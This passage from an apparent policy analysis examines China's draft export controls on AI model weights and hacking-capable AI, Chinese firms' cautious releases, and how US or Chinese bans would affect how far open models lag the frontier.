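- it ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, meets the second condition. The third would probably cover smaller models from other leading publishers, since open models ranked fifth to eighth on the Artificial Analysis index at the start of September. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the draft more narrowly, as covering such models only if their developers trained them on data that China considers important to national security or the economy. The two law firms treat training on such data as a separate category, and a publisher would be safer following their reading.

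The draft would require a licence for the best Chinese weights, but it makes large exceptions, so it might not end open replication. The table shows how the draft would treat different ways of offering a restricted model abroad.

| How the model reaches foreign users | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, app or website | Not controlled |
| As weights that are already public | Not controlled |
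| As newly published open weights | Controlled, with an automatic licence |
| On the developer's own servers abroad | Controlled, but may qualify for an automatic licence |
| On somebody else's servers abroad, with unpublished weights | Controlled |

What happens to open replication depends on the third row. A new model is not yet public, so its developer would need permission to publish it, but the ministry says permission would be automatic and practically immediate. Its statement, reproduced in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), presents this as support for open source. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies not to treat the exceptions as law yet. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the whole list as a proposal.

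One part has been in force since 16 October. Companies must now register with the ministry before exporting any of the listed technologies, and licensing model weights to foreign users counts as exporting. Six days later, an account linked to Chinese state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration and the procedures for open release, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* reports that MiniMax confirmed it had registered some recent and forthcoming models. On 4 November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model well above the proposed size limit. So far, the registration requirement has delayed releases by days at most.

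### Limits on hacking ability

The draft is much stricter about hacking. It would ban the export of AI technology that generates malicious code and evades detection, if the technology met certain thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Banned technologies cannot get the automatic licences available for restricted ones, so if officials decided that a new general-purpose model fell under the ban, its developer apparently could not publish it at all. The draft does not make clear how good at hacking a programming model could become before the ban applied.

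Chinese companies have become more careful. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen without releasing the weights. Both decisions followed the draft, but it may not have caused them. Alibaba had already kept its flagships closed in 2025, before any such proposal. Moonshot put K3.1 Pro on sale a week after the draft appeared, which is too little time to filter training data and retrain a model. Moonshot might still have known what was coming, because officials had been consulting the industry since the first half of the year.

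If a publisher weakens or withholds a model because it expects the state to object, outsiders will struggle to tell this apart from Cottier's second route. Yao Shunyu, now Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models would soon be able to do real harm in hacking and then in biology. That view could come from his own judgement, official pressure, or both. Whatever its source, the likely result for now is a filtered release like Moonshot's.

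The draft also gives companies a commercial reason to keep their models closed. Publishing weights would require a licence, even if it were granted automatically, but selling access through an API would not. A company already tempted to keep its best model for paying customers would avoid some legal uncertainty by doing so.

Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off open models, but is not doing so. The registration system supports this argument, because officials could turn an automatic licence into a real review without writing a new law. If each review took three months, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been about 155 days behind the frontier when its weights appeared, instead of 64. That would be a marked decline in open replication, though the lag would still be well within Cottier's one-year standard.

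China seems unlikely to stop open releases completely while its government promotes open source and its companies depend on open releases to win users abroad. The most likely reason for a change would be a serious attack using a Chinese open model, especially one on targets inside China. CrowdStrike, an American security firm, has already reported that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organizations in 14 countries.

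### What a ban could reach

Lambert argues that a national ban cannot work because another country would publish a similarly strong model. No government can recall copies or command a foreign publisher, but governments do have power over the companies that make models convenient to use. The table compares the main options, most of which no government has adopted.

| Government action | What it could stop | What it would leave |
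|---|---|---|
| US bars cloud companies from hosting Chinese models | Easy access for American businesses | Downloads, foreign hosts and new Chinese releases |
| US makes companies disclose their use of Chinese models | Use by companies that fear bad publicity | Private and criminal use |
| US requires approval before American companies publish weights | New open models from Meta and Amazon | Chinese models |
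| EU orders a publisher to withdraw a model | Official distribution in Europe | Existing copies and other countries |
| China refuses export licences | New weights from Chinese developers | Published weights and American publishers |

A ban on hosting would affect the largest models most, because few users can run them without a cloud company. But it would mainly affect people who obey the law, since criminals could rent chips abroad. Even a milder measure could push honest users towards worse suppliers. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, warned that scaring off the big cloud companies would drive start-ups "to sketchier providers".

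American restrictions on use would still let Moonshot publish open weights for everyone else, but they could indirectly reduce the supply by cutting developers' income. Moonshot's licence requires large hosting companies to reach a separate agreement with it, and Z.ai offers its models through Amazon's cloud. If they lost American customers, both would have less money to develop their next models.

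A Chinese ban would directly reduce the supply, but the effect would take time to show. If Chinese developers had published nothing after 3 December, people could still have used the copies they had, but the lag would have kept growing from 93 days. If American publishers stayed about as far behind as Amazon's Ergo was at release, one of them would match K3.1 Pro in late February 2027, and the lag would then stay near six months or somewhat longer between releases. If American publishers also stopped and nobody replaced them, the lag would reach Cottier's one-year limit on 1 September 2027.

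Washington and Beijing would both have to act to restrict nearly all the supply of open models. The Chinese commerce ministry says it wants to work with other countries on the uncontrolled spread of AI technology, but in the same statement it promised to make open releases easier. In Washington, the plan for companies to disclose their use of Chinese models was meant to avoid angering either Beijing or American industry.
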